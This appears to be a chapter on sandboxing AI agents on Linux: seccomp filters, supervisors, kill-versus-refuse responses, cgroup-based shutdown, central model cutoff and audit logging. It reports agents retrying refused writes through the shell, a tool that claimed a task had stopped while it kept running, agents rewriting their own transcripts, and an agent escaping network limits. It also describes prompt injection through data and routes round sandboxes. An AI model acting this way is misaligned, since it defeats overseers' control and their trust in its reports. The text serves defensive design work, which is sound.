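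Allowlists have the opposite problem of blocking legitimate work, sometimes long after testing. Programs usually make system calls through the C library, a standard collection of code that most Linux programs share, and the library determines which calls are made. Before version 2.26 of glibc, the usual C library on Linux, its open function could use the open system call. Since that version, it has used openat on every architecture. An allowlist that allowed open but not openat would have kept a program from opening any file after this update, although neither the program nor the filter had changed.

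Some other library functions also don't make the system calls their names suggest. The library's fork function calls clone, and its exit function ends the process with exit_group. On many machines, a program can read the clock without entering the kernel, so a filter has no effect on the read. On a machine where the same function does make a system call, the filter may refuse it, so a program that works on the developer's laptop can fail on a server.

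A developer can find out which calls a program needs by running it under a filter that logs each call and allows it. Rossi and colleagues took a similar approach with their nine servers, recording calls while the servers ran their own test suites. Every server passed the same suites again with the resulting allowlists in force. This doesn't show that the lists are complete, because the second run exercised the same code as the first. The suites covered 79.3% of the code on average, and the rest might need calls that the lists omit. Tools that analyse a program's code without running it tend instead to allow calls that the program never makes.

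A fixed worker that turns surveys into tables can run with a short list of allowed system calls, but an agent's shell needs a long one because it might start a compiler, a database or a test suite. Docker's default filter also has to accommodate almost any program. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) counted 361 system calls that this filter always allows in a version current in May 2026. Any call that no rule allows returns an error, so a list this long still blocks calls that hardly any program needs, as well as new ones by default. But it can't enforce "network: none", because it has to allow the sockets that ordinary programs in containers need.

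Choosing the right error for blocked calls can make an allowlist less fragile. If a filter returns ENOSYS ("Function not implemented") for a newer call, many libraries fall back on an older one, as they would on an older kernel. If it returns EPERM, the library may treat the operation as forbidden and not try the older call.

### Asking a supervisor

Some decisions need more information than a filter receives. Since Linux 5.0, a filter has been able to pass a call to a supervisor, an ordinary process outside the restricted one, through a feature called user notification. The Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* describes the steps, which for the survey worker would be:

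1. The worker installs a filter with a special flag and receives a file descriptor for notifications. It passes this descriptor to the supervisor.
2. The worker calls openat, and the filter returns the verdict "ask the supervisor". The kernel suspends the thread that made the call.
3. The supervisor reads a notification with the call number, the arguments, the thread's ID and a number that identifies this request.
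4. If it needs the path, the supervisor reads the text from the worker's memory.
5. The supervisor replies, and the worker's thread continues.

The supervisor can reply with an error. It can also do the work itself and return the result, for example by opening the file and placing the new descriptor in the worker (possible since Linux 5.9). Or it can tell the kernel to continue with the worker's original call (possible since Linux 5.5).

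With user notification, a supervisor can supply a file that the task needs only at a later step, while the worker makes an ordinary openat call. The supervisor can also keep track of earlier calls, so it could allow one execve and refuse the next.

If the supervisor exits and closes its notification descriptor, later calls that would trigger a notification fail with ENOSYS, so the worker doesn't gain access. If another filter returns a stricter verdict, the kernel applies that verdict without notifying the supervisor. A worker that can still install filters could therefore hide calls from its supervisor, but those calls wouldn't run.

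### The gap between checking and using

User notification reintroduces the time-of-check to time-of-use race that filters avoid by not following addresses. Suppose the supervisor reads the path "/data/survey.csv" from the worker's memory, approves it and tells the kernel to continue. The kernel then reads the path again from the same memory. If another of the worker's threads has changed the path in the meantime, the kernel opens a file that the supervisor didn't approve.

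Garfinkel knew the problem from Janus, an earlier Linux sandbox. Like user notification, Janus suspended a program at each sensitive call while a separate process decided whether to allow it. In the general pattern Garfinkel describes, the monitor approves an operation whose meaning depends on state that can change. The state then changes, and the system carries out an operation that the monitor did not approve. Simple values are safe because the kernel copies them from registers at the start of the call, but paths and network addresses stay in the program's memory, where they can change before the kernel uses them.

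Janus closed this gap with a kernel module that, unlike seccomp, copied such arguments into kernel memory before the check and had the kernel use the copy. The module had under 2,000 lines of code, about a quarter of them for this purpose.

Protecting the text of a file path isn't enough, because the same path can later lead to a different file. Another process may replace a symbolic link or rename a folder after the check. Garfinkel describes several attempts to prevent this by refusing more and more operations on links. Each attempt left another way to cause the race, and Garfinkel concludes that refusing calls can't solve the problem in general.

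The Linux man-pages therefore warn that user notification "can not be used to implement a security policy". This warning is broader than the reason they give, which concerns the "continue" reply that lets the original call run. A supervisor can avoid the race over arguments if it never sends that reply and instead reads the argument once, checks its own copy and performs the operation with that copy. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) uses this method for network connections. The "continue" reply is also safe if another control, such as Landlock, would block the call even with changed arguments.

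Acting for the worker has its own risks, however. The supervisor opens files with its own rights, so the worker's Landlock rules don't apply, and a mistake in the supervisor's check can give the worker a file that the kernel would have refused. A relative path may lead the supervisor to a different file if its current folder differs from the worker's. Links can also change between the supervisor's check and its attempt to open the file, although openat2 has options that reject symbolic links or paths leading outside a given folder.

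The worker can also abandon a call while the supervisor is handling it, for example when a signal interrupts the call, and then reuse the memory that held the path. The supervisor would then read meaningless text. If the worker has exited and another process now has its ID, the supervisor would read that process's memory instead. After reading the text and before using it, the supervisor therefore has to check with the kernel that the request is still valid. Because there are many such details, a supervisor should handle only the few cases that fixed rules can't express.

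### What filtering costs

Seccomp filters add little delay, but asking a supervisor adds much more. Rossi and colleagues timed getpid, a call that only returns the process's ID, on an AMD Threadripper 2950X running Linux 6.8.0. The call took 217 nanoseconds under an enforcing filter and 5,167 nanoseconds, about 24 times as long, when user notification referred it to a supervisor. Both times include the call itself.

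Long filters used to slow system calls more than short ones, because an allowlist compares the call number with one entry after another. The kernel repeated this for every call, even though the result for read was always the same. *Constant-action bitmaps for seccomp()* (Corbet, 2020) describes a change that has the kernel work through a filter once for each call number when a process installs it. If the filter allows a call without examining its arguments, the kernel records this and skips the filter whenever the process makes that call. According to the Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'seccomp-v5.11-rc1'*, many filters in real use now add the same small delay however long they are.

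The shortcut doesn't help with calls whose arguments the filter examines. If the survey worker's filter checked whether each openat call was for reading or writing, the kernel would run the filter for every openat call but still skip it for read and write. Each extra filter adds time when the kernel can't skip the filters. *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF* (2023) attributes the added time mainly to protections against Spectre, a family of processor flaws.

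A supervisor that performs an operation itself adds more delay than one that only allows or denies it. Wang and Zheng sent 256-byte messages back and forth between two sandboxed programs on an AMD Ryzen 5 5500U with Linux 6.18. The median round trip took 55 microseconds when the supervisor handled each message and 20 microseconds without a sandbox. They consider the difference unimportant for agents, whose requests to a language model take 100 milliseconds to 10 seconds. Their view is reasonable for network traffic like this, but a program that performs millions of small file operations would slow down noticeably if each went through a supervisor.

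## Choosing between ending the process and refusing the operation

When the survey worker tried to create a network socket, its filter returned an error and the worker carried on. The filter could instead have ended the worker immediately. Access control lists and Landlock can only refuse an operation, so on Linux the choice exists mainly for rules that seccomp filters enforce, such as "network: none" and "programs: none". For file rules, a supervisor would have to notice the violation and end the process.

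### What the program experiences

The Linux man-pages and the Linux kernel documentation describe eight responses. Applied to the worker's socket call, from strictest to most lenient, they work as follows:

| Response | Does the call run? | What the worker experiences | What others can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the process | No | All its threads stop at once | The parent gets an exit status that names the signal SIGSYS |
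| End the thread | No | The calling thread stops and any others continue | Little, while other threads keep the process alive |
| Send a signal | No | It receives SIGSYS, with the number of the blocked call | The parent sees SIGSYS if the signal ends the process |
| Return an error | No | The call fails with an error number | Nothing, unless the worker reports it or the kernel logs it |
| Ask a supervisor | The supervisor decides | It waits, then gets the supervisor's result | The supervisor gets the call's number and arguments |
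| Notify a debugger | The debugger decides | It waits while the debugger skips, changes or passes the call | The debugger can inspect the call |
| Log | Yes | Nothing unusual | The kernel's log has an entry |
| Allow | Yes | Nothing unusual | Nothing |

A program can't intercept the first response, ending the process. Normally it can register a handler, a function that runs when a signal arrives, but the kernel ignores the SIGSYS handler when a filter ends the process. The worker therefore can't finish its table or delete temporary files. The kernel also produces a core dump, a copy of the process's memory that programmers use for debugging. The survey worker's core dump may contain people's answers, so the developer should check where the system stores it.

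Ending a single thread is rarely a good idea because, according to the Linux man-pages, it will probably leave the process in an inconsistent and possibly corrupt state. For example, the ended thread may have held a lock that the other threads then wait for indefinitely.

If the filter responds to a blocked call by sending the SIGSYS signal, the program's handler can identify the call. It can then supply a return value as if the call had run, or save the program's work and exit. Without a handler, SIGSYS ends the process. Sending a signal suits a program whose author wants a tidy exit or a useful crash report, but is much less suitable for hostile code, because an attacker who controls the program may also control the handler and use it to keep the program running.

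Returning an error is the mildest response that always blocks the call. The filter chooses the error number and can choose zero, which makes the call look successful even though the kernel did nothing. The setuid attack described earlier relies on this. A filter for an agent should return a nonzero error number, because a model that gets no sign of failure is likely to report the task as complete.

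The two responses are also logged differently. The kernel logs when it ends a process or thread, unless an administrator has excluded that action from logging. It logs a refused operation if the program that installed the filter set a logging flag, available since Linux 4.14, or if an administrator has configured auditing for the process.

### The case for ending the process

OpenBSD, a security-focused Unix-like system, ends the process by default. Its pledge system call, documented in *pledge(2)*, lets a program declare which of about three dozen groups of operations it will still need. The survey worker could promise "stdio rpath wpath cpath", which covers basic input and output and reading, writing, creating and removing files. If the worker later tries to open an internet connection, the kernel kills it with a signal it can't catch.

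The program's author normally writes the promise, so a call outside it means that either the author made a mistake or somebody else now controls the program, for example through a data file that exploits a bug in the code that reads it. In the second case, returning an error would stop the connection but leave the intruder in control of a running process that still has the survey data in memory and can still write false figures to /out.

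Continuing after an error can be risky even without an intruder. OpenBSD later added an option to return an error instead of killing the process. The text introducing it, which the blogger bsdb0y reproduces, warns that "libraries and programs are full of unchecked system calls". A program that ignores a failed call keeps running in a state its author never tested, which can make it easier to exploit. The FreeBSD services that never checked whether setuid had worked had this flaw.

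Ending the process also limits how many system calls an attacker can try. If a blocked call only returns an error, the attacker can try thousands more per second until one turns up that the filter's author forgot to block. Ending the process at the first blocked call forces the attacker to break in again before trying another.

Ending the process can make a violation easier to recognise. EPERM can come from a filter or from an ordinary lack of privileges, and the error number alone doesn't show which. An exit status that names SIGSYS is much harder to mistake for an everyday failure, but the harness may never receive it. Agents usually run commands through a shell, which receives the status as the parent process. If the command line then runs another step, the harness may see only the result of the last step. The kernel's log is a more reliable record, and it can cover errors as well as kills.

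This reasoning works best for a fixed program with a tested list of the calls it needs. It is less convincing for a shell in which a model makes up commands, because nobody can know beforehand which calls those commands will need. According to the text that bsdb0y reproduces, OpenBSD's developers introduced the error option because a program that starts another may be wrong about what the other will do, for example when it starts an editor without network access. A harness faces the same uncertainty with almost every command it runs.

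### What a monitor can enforce by halting a program

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program step by step and halts it when the next step would break the rule. The monitor has information about what the program has done so far, but not about what the program will do later or would have done with different input.

This rules out a good many policies. The monitor must be able to judge each run by itself, it can't excuse a violation in the hope that a later step will repair it, and it must be able to recognise any bad run after a finite number of steps. Schneider shows that only safety properties, rules of the form "this bad thing never happens", meet these conditions. If r is a run with steps r₁, r₂ and so on, a safety property satisfies:

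```
r breaks the rule  ⇒  for some i, every run that begins r₁ … rᵢ breaks it
```

In other words, every bad run has a point of no return, and the monitor has to halt the program just before it.

Schneider's simplest example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states:

| State | The program reads a file | The program sends a message | The program does anything else |
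|---|---|---|---|
| No file read (start) | Allow, and switch to "file read" | Allow | Allow |
| File read | Allow | **Halt** | Allow |

Under a rule against sending after reading a file, the monitor lets a program send a message, read a file and do a calculation, but halts it when it tries to send again. A seccomp filter alone can't enforce this rule, but a supervisor that receives the calls can. Schneider adds that the rule holds only if the monitor detects every way of reading and sending. For an agent, writing to a folder that another program uploads would also count as sending.

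Access control is a safety property, so a halting monitor can enforce all five lines of the survey worker's declaration. It can't enforce a rule that information from /data must not influence what the worker sends out, because checking that requires knowing what the worker would have sent if the data had been different. It also can't guarantee that a program eventually gets a resource it needs, because a program that is still waiting might get it later. It can't enforce some safety properties either, such as a fixed limit on how many seconds anyone may wait for a resource, because time keeps passing even after the monitor halts a program.

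Schneider admits that halting a program might seem draconian and considers having the monitor notify the program instead, so that it can take a different step. Letting the monitor choose between halting and notifying would not change the set of policies it can enforce. Requiring it always to notify would shrink the set, because under some policies no further step is acceptable. For example, if a program must take some action within 100 steps and hasn't done so after the hundredth, anything it does next comes too late. Schneider leaves open whether many policies of this kind matter in practice.

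With file and network permissions, the kernel can refuse an operation, such as opening a login key, before any violation happens, and the worker can go on to do something permitted. Halting and refusing therefore enforce the same permission list, and Schneider's result gives no reason to prefer either for an agent. The result also doesn't account for lost work. A monitor that halted every program before its first step would never allow a violation of a safety property, but it would be useless because no program could do any work.

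### Monitors that suppress or insert actions

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) replied that a monitor can do more than halt a program. They treat it as an editor of the program's stream of actions. A truncation automaton, their version of Schneider's monitor, can only halt the program. A suppression automaton can also drop individual actions and let the program continue. An insertion automaton can halt the program or add actions, and an edit automaton can do all of these.

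A monitor's output must obey the policy (soundness), and a run that already obeyed the policy must keep its meaning (transparency). Under the strictest reading of transparency, the monitor has to pass on each action of a good run before it considers the next. If the program may also take any actions in any order, all four monitors enforce exactly the safety properties, so the extra abilities add nothing. This is because a monitor that has altered a run that looked bad can't restore the original if a later step would have made the run acceptable.

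The differences appear when the monitor can rely on some knowledge of the program. In one example, every program acquires a resource, uses it at most twice and releases it. The operators then find that their system can't cope with two uses and want to allow only one. A program that tries to use the resource twice produces these results:

| Monitor | Actions that reach the system |
|---|---|
| None | acquire, use, use, release |
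| Can only halt | acquire, use |
| Can halt or suppress | acquire, use, release |
| Can halt or insert | acquire, use, release (the monitor adds the release, then halts the program) |

The monitor that can only halt the process prevents the second use but leaves the resource taken. If the resource is a lock on the tables in /out, other programs may then wait for it indefinitely.

Suppression also helps when two different runs have the same effect. Ligatti and colleagues describe a system where logging in without authentication and then with it has the same effect as the authenticated login alone. A monitor that enforces authenticated logins can't allow the unauthenticated attempt, because an authenticated one may never follow. If it halts the program, it may end a run that was about to become acceptable. It can instead suppress the attempt and wait, which works whether or not an authenticated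 login follows.

A filter that returns an error is close to a suppression automaton, although the formal model leaves out the error message. That message can matter a good deal with an agent because it influences what the model does next. Insertion corresponds roughly to a supervisor that cleans up before it ends a process. The supervisor must be able to perform the cleanup actions itself, and Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor can't insert an action that depends on a password it doesn't have.

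### The case for refusing the operation

Many violations by agents are probably harmless. A model may guess the wrong folder for a file, or run a test suite that checks for updates when it starts. Skills' permission declarations are also often incomplete, mostly through oversight according to Wu and colleagues. Killing a skill for every unlisted operation would therefore crash many well-meant ones. If the kernel instead refuses the operation and returns an error, the model can report the missing permission and the user can decide whether to add it.

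Ordinary programs also make system calls that they can do without. If a library tries a newer call first and the filter kills the process for it, the library can't fall back on an older one. In a bug report to the Go programming language project, an Android app crashed when it called Go's built-in print function. The apparent cause was a blocked call named access, which only checks whether a process may use a certain file. The reporter's tests ran without problems on three other types of processor.

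Killing a process can destroy work too. In the earlier example, the worker opened /out/table.csv with flags that empty the file before writing. If the filter ends the worker halfway through, the old table is gone and the new one is incomplete. Programs often write data in batches, so any rows the worker had finished but not yet written are also lost.

Ending a process loses much more if the process is the agent itself than if it is a worker that the harness started for one command. *Quine* (Ke, 2026) describes a system that runs each agent as an ordinary process and keeps the conversation in that process's memory. When the process ends, files survive, but the conversation is lost unless the agent has saved it elsewhere.

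Finally, an attacker can exploit a rule that ends the process to stop the agent's job. If one answer in the survey contains an instruction to fetch a web page, the agent may follow it. A rule that refuses the connection allows the job to continue, but one that ends the process lets whoever typed the answer stop the job without any access to the machine. If the harness automatically restarts the job on the same file, the agent may encounter the same instruction again. The attack does more damage if the rule kills an MCP server that several agents share.

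### A persistent agent can continue after either response

A drawback of refusal is that the agent may try another route, as in the tests where a model used the shell to complete a write that the file tool had refused. When one kernel rule covers both tools, the second attempt also fails, and repeated attempts mostly waste time. They are still a risk because the agent may eventually find a route that the rule doesn't cover, such as an MCP server running outside the sandbox.

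Ending the worker doesn't solve this, because the model runs outside it and the harness that passes on the model's commands is usually a separate process that survives. The shell prints something like "Bad system call", the harness adds that line to the prompt, and the model can start another worker with a different command. The model receives a failed tool call whether the command was killed or refused.

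Ending the process stops further attempts by an intruder inside it, such as code that has exploited a bug in the worker. It doesn't stop further attempts by a model that a web page has misled, unless something also stops the harness from issuing more commands. Stopping the harness means ending or pausing the whole session, which is much more disruptive if the violation was innocent.

The wording of an error may also matter. "Permission denied" doesn't show whether the agent made a mistake or met a deliberate limit. A message that includes the rule is more useful to a model that tries to stay within its limits and to the user who reads the log. A misled agent would also learn from it which operation is blocked, but it would find that out in a few attempts anyway, so the clearer message seems better.

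### What existing systems do

OpenBSD's pledge uses both responses. Most violations kill the process, but a promise called "error" makes forbidden calls fail with ENOSYS instead. It also makes later requests for more permissions appear to succeed while the kernel ignores them, so that a restricted child program that expects different permissions can keep running. *evolution of seccomp* (kees, 2015), written shortly before OpenBSD first released pledge, compares it with seccomp and lists signals, tracing and returned errors among the responses seccomp offers besides killing the process.

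OpenBSD restricts access to file paths with a separate call, unveil, which hides the whole file system from a program except for the paths named in the call. According to OpenBSD's *unveil*, a program that tries to use a forbidden path gets an error and keeps running. The error is EACCES if the path is visible but the program lacks the permission it needs, and ENOENT ("No such file or directory") if no rule covers the path. The developers warn that programs misbehave badly when their files unexpectedly disappear.

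This division makes sense because a program's code mostly determines which kinds of call it makes, so an unexpected kind is a sign that something is wrong with the code. The files it opens often depend on what a user typed, and a mistyped path doesn't justify killing the process. With an agent, the distinction is less clear because the model chooses both the programs and the paths. OpenBSD's unveil also fits agents poorly because its restrictions disappear when a process loads a new program, so a harness can't use them to confine the commands it starts. Pledge does let a process set promises for the next program.

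Docker refuses unlisted system calls with a "Permission Denied" error. It describes its default profile as moderately protective while offering wide application compatibility. Killing the process on every unlisted call would break software that works fine when the call returns an error.

Android ends an app that makes a blocked system call, but it allows most calls. According to Lawrence (2017), an Android security engineer, the filter in Android 8 allows every call that Android's C library uses, the calls that Android needs to start, and those that popular apps made during Google's compatibility tests. That left 17 of 271 calls blocked on 64-bit ARM processors and 70 of 364 on 32-bit ones. When an app crashes because of a blocked call, the log shows which call it was. Android's source code uses the signal response for this, not the one that ends the process directly.

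Firefox also uses the signal. According to Mozilla's wiki, a handler logs the blocked call, starts the crash reporter and then terminates the process. But in a copy of the handler's source code, it ends the process only if a "crash on error" setting is on. Otherwise it logs the violation and returns, and the call fails with ENOSYS. The handler first gives other code a chance to deal with the call, and in Mozilla's official copy it reports a violation only if the result is still ENOSYS. Firefox can thus end the process, return an error or supply a substitute result, depending on the call and the setting.

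Among systems built for agents, Scarab takes the stricter option and ends the process. Its documentation, *Seccomp-BPF*, describes a background program that generates a filter for each agent from its trust level and declared capabilities. If the agent's process makes an unlisted call, the kernel kills it with SIGSYS. The list for "untrusted" agents has only seven calls, including read, write and the two exit calls, and doesn't allow opening files. Most ordinary programs open library files when they start, so few could run under it. Higher trust levels add file access, then network access, and finally nearly all calls. Scarab's tests confirm that forbidden calls trigger SIGSYS, but not that agents can finish useful work under these lists.

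Rivet's agentOS, which runs an agent's code in a virtual machine, refuses the operation. Rivet's *Permissions* states that a denied operation fails with EACCES before it touches any resource on the host. If the policy denies network access and the agent's code requests a page, the error message gives the address and adds "blocked by network.http policy". The default policy denies network access but allows files and child processes, because both exist only inside the virtual machine.

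The draft specification by UAAPS also requires refusal. It lists six violations involving files, the network and shell commands, and requires the same response to each: "Deny + log", with a structured error for the user. Telling the user as well as the model is a good idea, since an agent may work around an error without mentioning it. But the specification doesn't call for a stronger response when an agent repeats a violation many times.

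The systems that kill the process mostly run software whose system calls someone has worked out in advance. OpenBSD's programs declare their own needs, Google tested its list against popular apps, and Mozilla writes both the browser and its filter. Docker and agentOS have to run whatever software a user or model supplies, and they return errors instead. Scarab kills the process even though nobody has worked out the software's calls in advance, which seems likely to cause needless crashes unless its users test the lists carefully.

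The survey worker resembles the first group because it is a fixed program with a short list of permitted operations. It is reasonable to end it when it tries to create a socket or load another program, provided the developer can restore a half-written table. For a shell in which the agent runs commands of its own choosing, returning an error and logging the attempt seems like the better default.

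That judgement is based on argument and on practice with ordinary software. No published trial appears to have compared the two responses using the same agents and tasks, measuring both the attacks stopped and the work lost. Li and colleagues observed what agents did after a refusal but didn't test termination.

| Violation | Response on the side of termination | Response on the side of refusal | Comparative trial on agents |
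|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file outside the declared paths | Return an error (OpenBSD's unveil) | Return an error (agentOS); deny and log (UAAPS) | None found |
| Writing or deleting outside the declared paths | Return an error (OpenBSD's unveil) | Return an error (agentOS); deny and log (UAAPS) | None found; refusal tested alone |
| Using the network when the declaration allows none | End the process (pledge, Scarab) | Return an error (agentOS); deny and log (UAAPS) | None found; refusal tested alone |
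| Contacting an unlisted host when some are allowed | No specific response, since pledge and Scarab's filters don't distinguish hosts | Return an error (agentOS); deny and log (UAAPS) | None found |
| Starting a program when the declaration allows none | End the process (pledge, Scarab) | Return an error (agentOS); deny and log (UAAPS) | None found |
| Making any other unlisted system call | End the process (Scarab, Android) | Return an error (Docker) | None found |

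## Ending every process and recovering afterwards

When a seccomp filter ends the survey worker for trying to create a socket, it ends only that process. That is enough because the worker's declaration allows no other programs. In an agent's shell, however, the command "run the tests" may start a test runner, a database and a web server. If the kernel ends the test runner for a violation, the other two keep running.

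### What one kill leaves running

When a process ends, its threads end too, unless the filter's author chose the response that ends only a single thread, but its child processes keep running. Linux gives each of these orphans a new parent, usually process number 1, the first program the system started, commonly called init. A process can also register as a "subreaper" to adopt orphans among its own descendants. An orphan keeps its user ID, Landlock rules and filters, so it has no more rights than before, but a search down the process tree from the harness no longer finds it.

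Orphans are easy to create by accident. A coding agent may start a development server as a background job, which the shell doesn't wait for. If the shell then exits, the server keeps running with init as its parent. A program can also detach on purpose by starting a child and exiting immediately, as background services have done for decades.

Killing the processes in a tree one by one is unreliable too, because any of them can start a new child after the harness has listed them. The kernel also reuses process numbers, so a listed number may belong to an unrelated program by the time the harness acts on it.

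In experiment E12, Li and colleagues tested whether agents can stop their own tasks. In five scripted runs per agent, they tried to stop a task by its ID with whatever mechanism the agent offers. Each agent behaved the same way in all five:

| Agent | Means of stopping a task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A stop tool that takes the task's ID | Reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running under init |
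| Codex CLI | Sends Ctrl-C to the task's terminal session | The task stopped |
| Gemini CLI | None, though it can list background processes | No stop possible |

Claude Code's result is arguably worse than having no stop tool, because a user who reads that the task has stopped has no reason to look for the process, and the agent's list no longer contains it. The researchers explain that a task ID can refer to a wrapper around the command instead of the process doing the work. Gemini CLI's IDs also refer to a wrapper shell. The researchers notified the vendors, so later versions may behave differently.

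Codex CLI stopped the right task, but Ctrl-C only makes the terminal send a signal, which a program can catch or ignore. The test therefore doesn't show that Codex CLI could stop a program that keeps running after the signal. Li and colleagues want task IDs that cover a process and all its descendants, and they want the harness to verify that the task has stopped. Linux already has most of the features this requires.

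### Process groups, PID namespaces and cgroup.kill

Every process belongs to a **process group**, and a child starts in its parent's group. The harness can start a command in a new group and later send one signal to the whole group. This needs no special rights, and the signal also reaches orphans, because adoption by init doesn't change a process's group. But a process can leave its group by calling setsid or setpgid. Interactive shells routinely do this to give each job its own group, so that the user can stop one job without stopping the others.

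A **PID namespace** is a private set of process numbers, and containers normally have one each. The first process in the namespace has number 1 and adopts orphaned processes, as init does for the whole machine. When that first process ends, the kernel kills every other process in the namespace. This includes detached processes, because they can't move to the outer namespace. Stopping one of AgentBound's Docker containers therefore normally ends everything that its MCP server started. The surviving process in E12 was also in a container, so deleting the container would have ended it. On a laptop with no container, it would have run until it finished or somebody found and stopped it.

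A **control group**, or cgroup, is a set of processes whose use of memory and other resources the kernel measures and limits. A child process starts in its parent's cgroup. Since Linux 5.14, every cgroup except the root has had a file named cgroup.kill. When a supervisor writes "1" to it, the kernel kills all processes in that cgroup and any cgroups beneath it, including processes that are just starting. The supervisor can then confirm that the stop worked by reading another file, cgroup.events, which shows whether the cgroup still contains live processes. Claude Code's tool evidently did not confirm that its stop had worked.

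| Method | What the harness does | How a process can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Process group | Starts the command in a new group, then signals the group | By calling setsid or setpgid |
| PID namespace | Starts the command in a new namespace, then kills its first process | No ordinary way from inside |
| cgroup.kill | Starts the command in its own cgroup, then writes "1" to the file | By moving to another cgroup, if it may write to the relevant files |

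The last escape is a real possibility for an agent that runs as the developer. On many Linux machines, systemd, the program that manages services, gives each user control over part of the cgroup hierarchy, so a process with the developer's user ID may be able to move itself to another cgroup in that part. The survey worker's Landlock rules prevent this because they allow writing only in /out. Running the agent under a separate account would also keep it out of the developer's part. With either protection in place, cgroup.kill seems the best choice for commands that run directly on the machine.

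None of these methods can end a process that a separate service started on the agent's behalf. If the agent asks a scheduler or Docker's background service to run a script, the script's process descends from that service and belongs to the service's cgroup. The best protection is to stop the agent from contacting such services. Version 9 of Landlock's interface can do this for services that listen on UNIX sockets with a path.

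A kill may not take effect at once, even when it reaches the right process. A process waiting for a broken disk or an unreachable network drive sometimes can't exit until the wait ends. This is another reason to check cgroup.events before recording that the process tree has stopped.

### Time to clean up

All three methods can end processes with SIGKILL, a signal that no program can catch, block or ignore. The kernel ends the process without running any more of its code. A program can catch SIGTERM, the usual request to stop, with a handler that finishes the current row, deletes temporary files, releases its locks and exits. It can also use the handler to ignore the request.

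Service managers therefore combine the two. By default, systemd sends SIGTERM to every process in a service's cgroup, then SIGKILL to any that remain after 90 seconds. Docker sends SIGTERM to a container's first process and waits 10 seconds before sending SIGKILL. That first process ignores SIGTERM unless it has a handler for it, so some containers take the full 10 seconds to stop. According to Li and colleagues, the three agents they tested lack a stop signal with an enforced grace period.

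A grace period makes sense when a user cancels a job or a task runs out of time. After a violation, it gives hostile code several more seconds to use whatever access it still has. The supervisor can instead suspend the processes by freezing their cgroup, record what is running, and then kill them. The supervisor then has to clean up, because the worker had no chance to do so.

Landlock and access control lists can only refuse an operation, and filters can't read paths, so a supervisor has to end a process that breaks a file rule. The supervisor can learn about the refusal from the kernel's audit records and then write to cgroup.kill. Until then, the worker can continue, but only with operations its rules allow.

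Alternatively, the filter can refer each openat call to the supervisor. If the path breaks a rule, the supervisor kills the whole cgroup while the calling thread is still suspended. The race over the path matters less than usual here, because Landlock controls access to the file. At worst, the supervisor misses a violation that Landlock blocks anyway, or kills a worker that broke no rule.

### Stopping the model as well

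After every process in the tree has ended, the model can issue another tool call, and the harness will start a new process. On a developer's machine, the user can end the harness. A company running thousands of agents needs a control that doesn't depend on every harness having a working stop button.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that OpenAI built for its research computers in 2026. The system connects to every research job that uses a model, including training, evaluation and data processing. It halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

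According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the monitoring system sends Control Room the ID of the job to stop. When that job next requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. A cache of earlier permission checks can delay the refusal by up to 35 seconds, and OpenAI aims to remove this delay. If Control Room fails, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, all requests from the jobs it covers are refused by default. Those jobs include all research jobs with OpenAI's most advanced models.

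OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, places sandboxes and monitoring alongside model training and safeguards that block dangerous requests. A Japanese account of it, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that the halt works whether or not a researcher's own program has a stop function. This applies the reference monitor's "always invoked" test to requests for model output instead of system calls.

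The 35 seconds start only when someone, or an automatic monitor, decides to stop the job. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training used a gap in its network restrictions to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job didn't stop for another 2.5 hours. A faster shutdown would have saved little of that time. OpenAI now has jobs stop automatically when its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, which addresses the delay before the decision to stop.

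Cutting off the model can also leave existing processes running. For example, a script started by an earlier tool call can keep copying files without further model output. A complete stop therefore requires both cutting off the model's access to the harness and ending the processes the harness has started.

### What a violation looks like afterwards

When a signal kills a command, the shell reports an exit status of 128 plus the signal's number. SIGSYS is number 31 on PCs and ARM machines, so the status is 159 when a seccomp filter kills a worker. SIGKILL is number 9, so its status is 137.

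| What happened | Status from the shell | What the kernel records by default |
|---|---|---|
| A filter ended the process | 159 | A seccomp audit record |
| A supervisor used cgroup.kill | 137 | Nothing about the reason |
| The machine ran out of memory and the kernel killed the process | 137 | A message naming the process |
| A filter returned an error | Whatever the program chooses, often 1 | Usually nothing |
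| Landlock returned an error | Whatever the program chooses, often 1 | A Landlock audit record in some cases |

These numbers are only clues to why a process ended. Any program can exit with status 159, and a shell reports this the same way as a kill by the filter. A parent that starts the worker directly can at least distinguish a signal from an ordinary exit. Status 137 is even more ambiguous, because processes are often killed for lack of memory. A supervisor that ends a process tree should therefore record the reason.

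Audit records carry more detail. Shortened records for the survey worker might look like this:

```
type=SECCOMP uid=1001 pid=4182 comm="worker" sig=31
    arch=c000003e syscall=41 code=0x80000000
type=LANDLOCK_ACCESS domain=1a6fdc66f
    blockers=fs.write_file path="/data/survey.csv"
```

In the seccomp record, call 41 is socket, the "arch" value stands for x86-64, and the code means "end the process". The record doesn't include the contents of the call's arguments, so it can't show which server a blocked connect call was for. The Landlock record gives the path and the access right the process lacked. Its "domain" number identifies the sandbox. With the first refusal, Landlock also writes a companion record that identifies the process that created the sandbox. A harness that starts other programs has to turn on Landlock's records.

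### A log the agent can't edit

The kernel's records don't show which tool call started a process or what the user had asked for. Li and colleagues propose an append-only log of every tool call, kept outside the agent, with a link from each action to the input that caused it. An investigator could then find the web page or file that led to a violation. For each violation, a useful entry would contain:

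- the time, the session and the tool call
- the process's number, start time, program and user ID (the start time matters because numbers recur)
- the attempted operation and the file or address
- the rule that refused it, and the version of the declaration it came from
- the response, and whether the supervisor confirmed that the tree was empty

It should leave out file contents and keys, or the log becomes another place from which they can leak.

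Agents already keep a session transcript, but it is poor evidence. In experiment E9, Claude Code and Codex CLI both rewrote their own transcripts in bypass mode. Gemini CLI did not, but only because a filter rejected the form of the shell command. An agent that follows a stranger's instructions could delete the record of it. Even an honest agent might remove lines while tidying up files.

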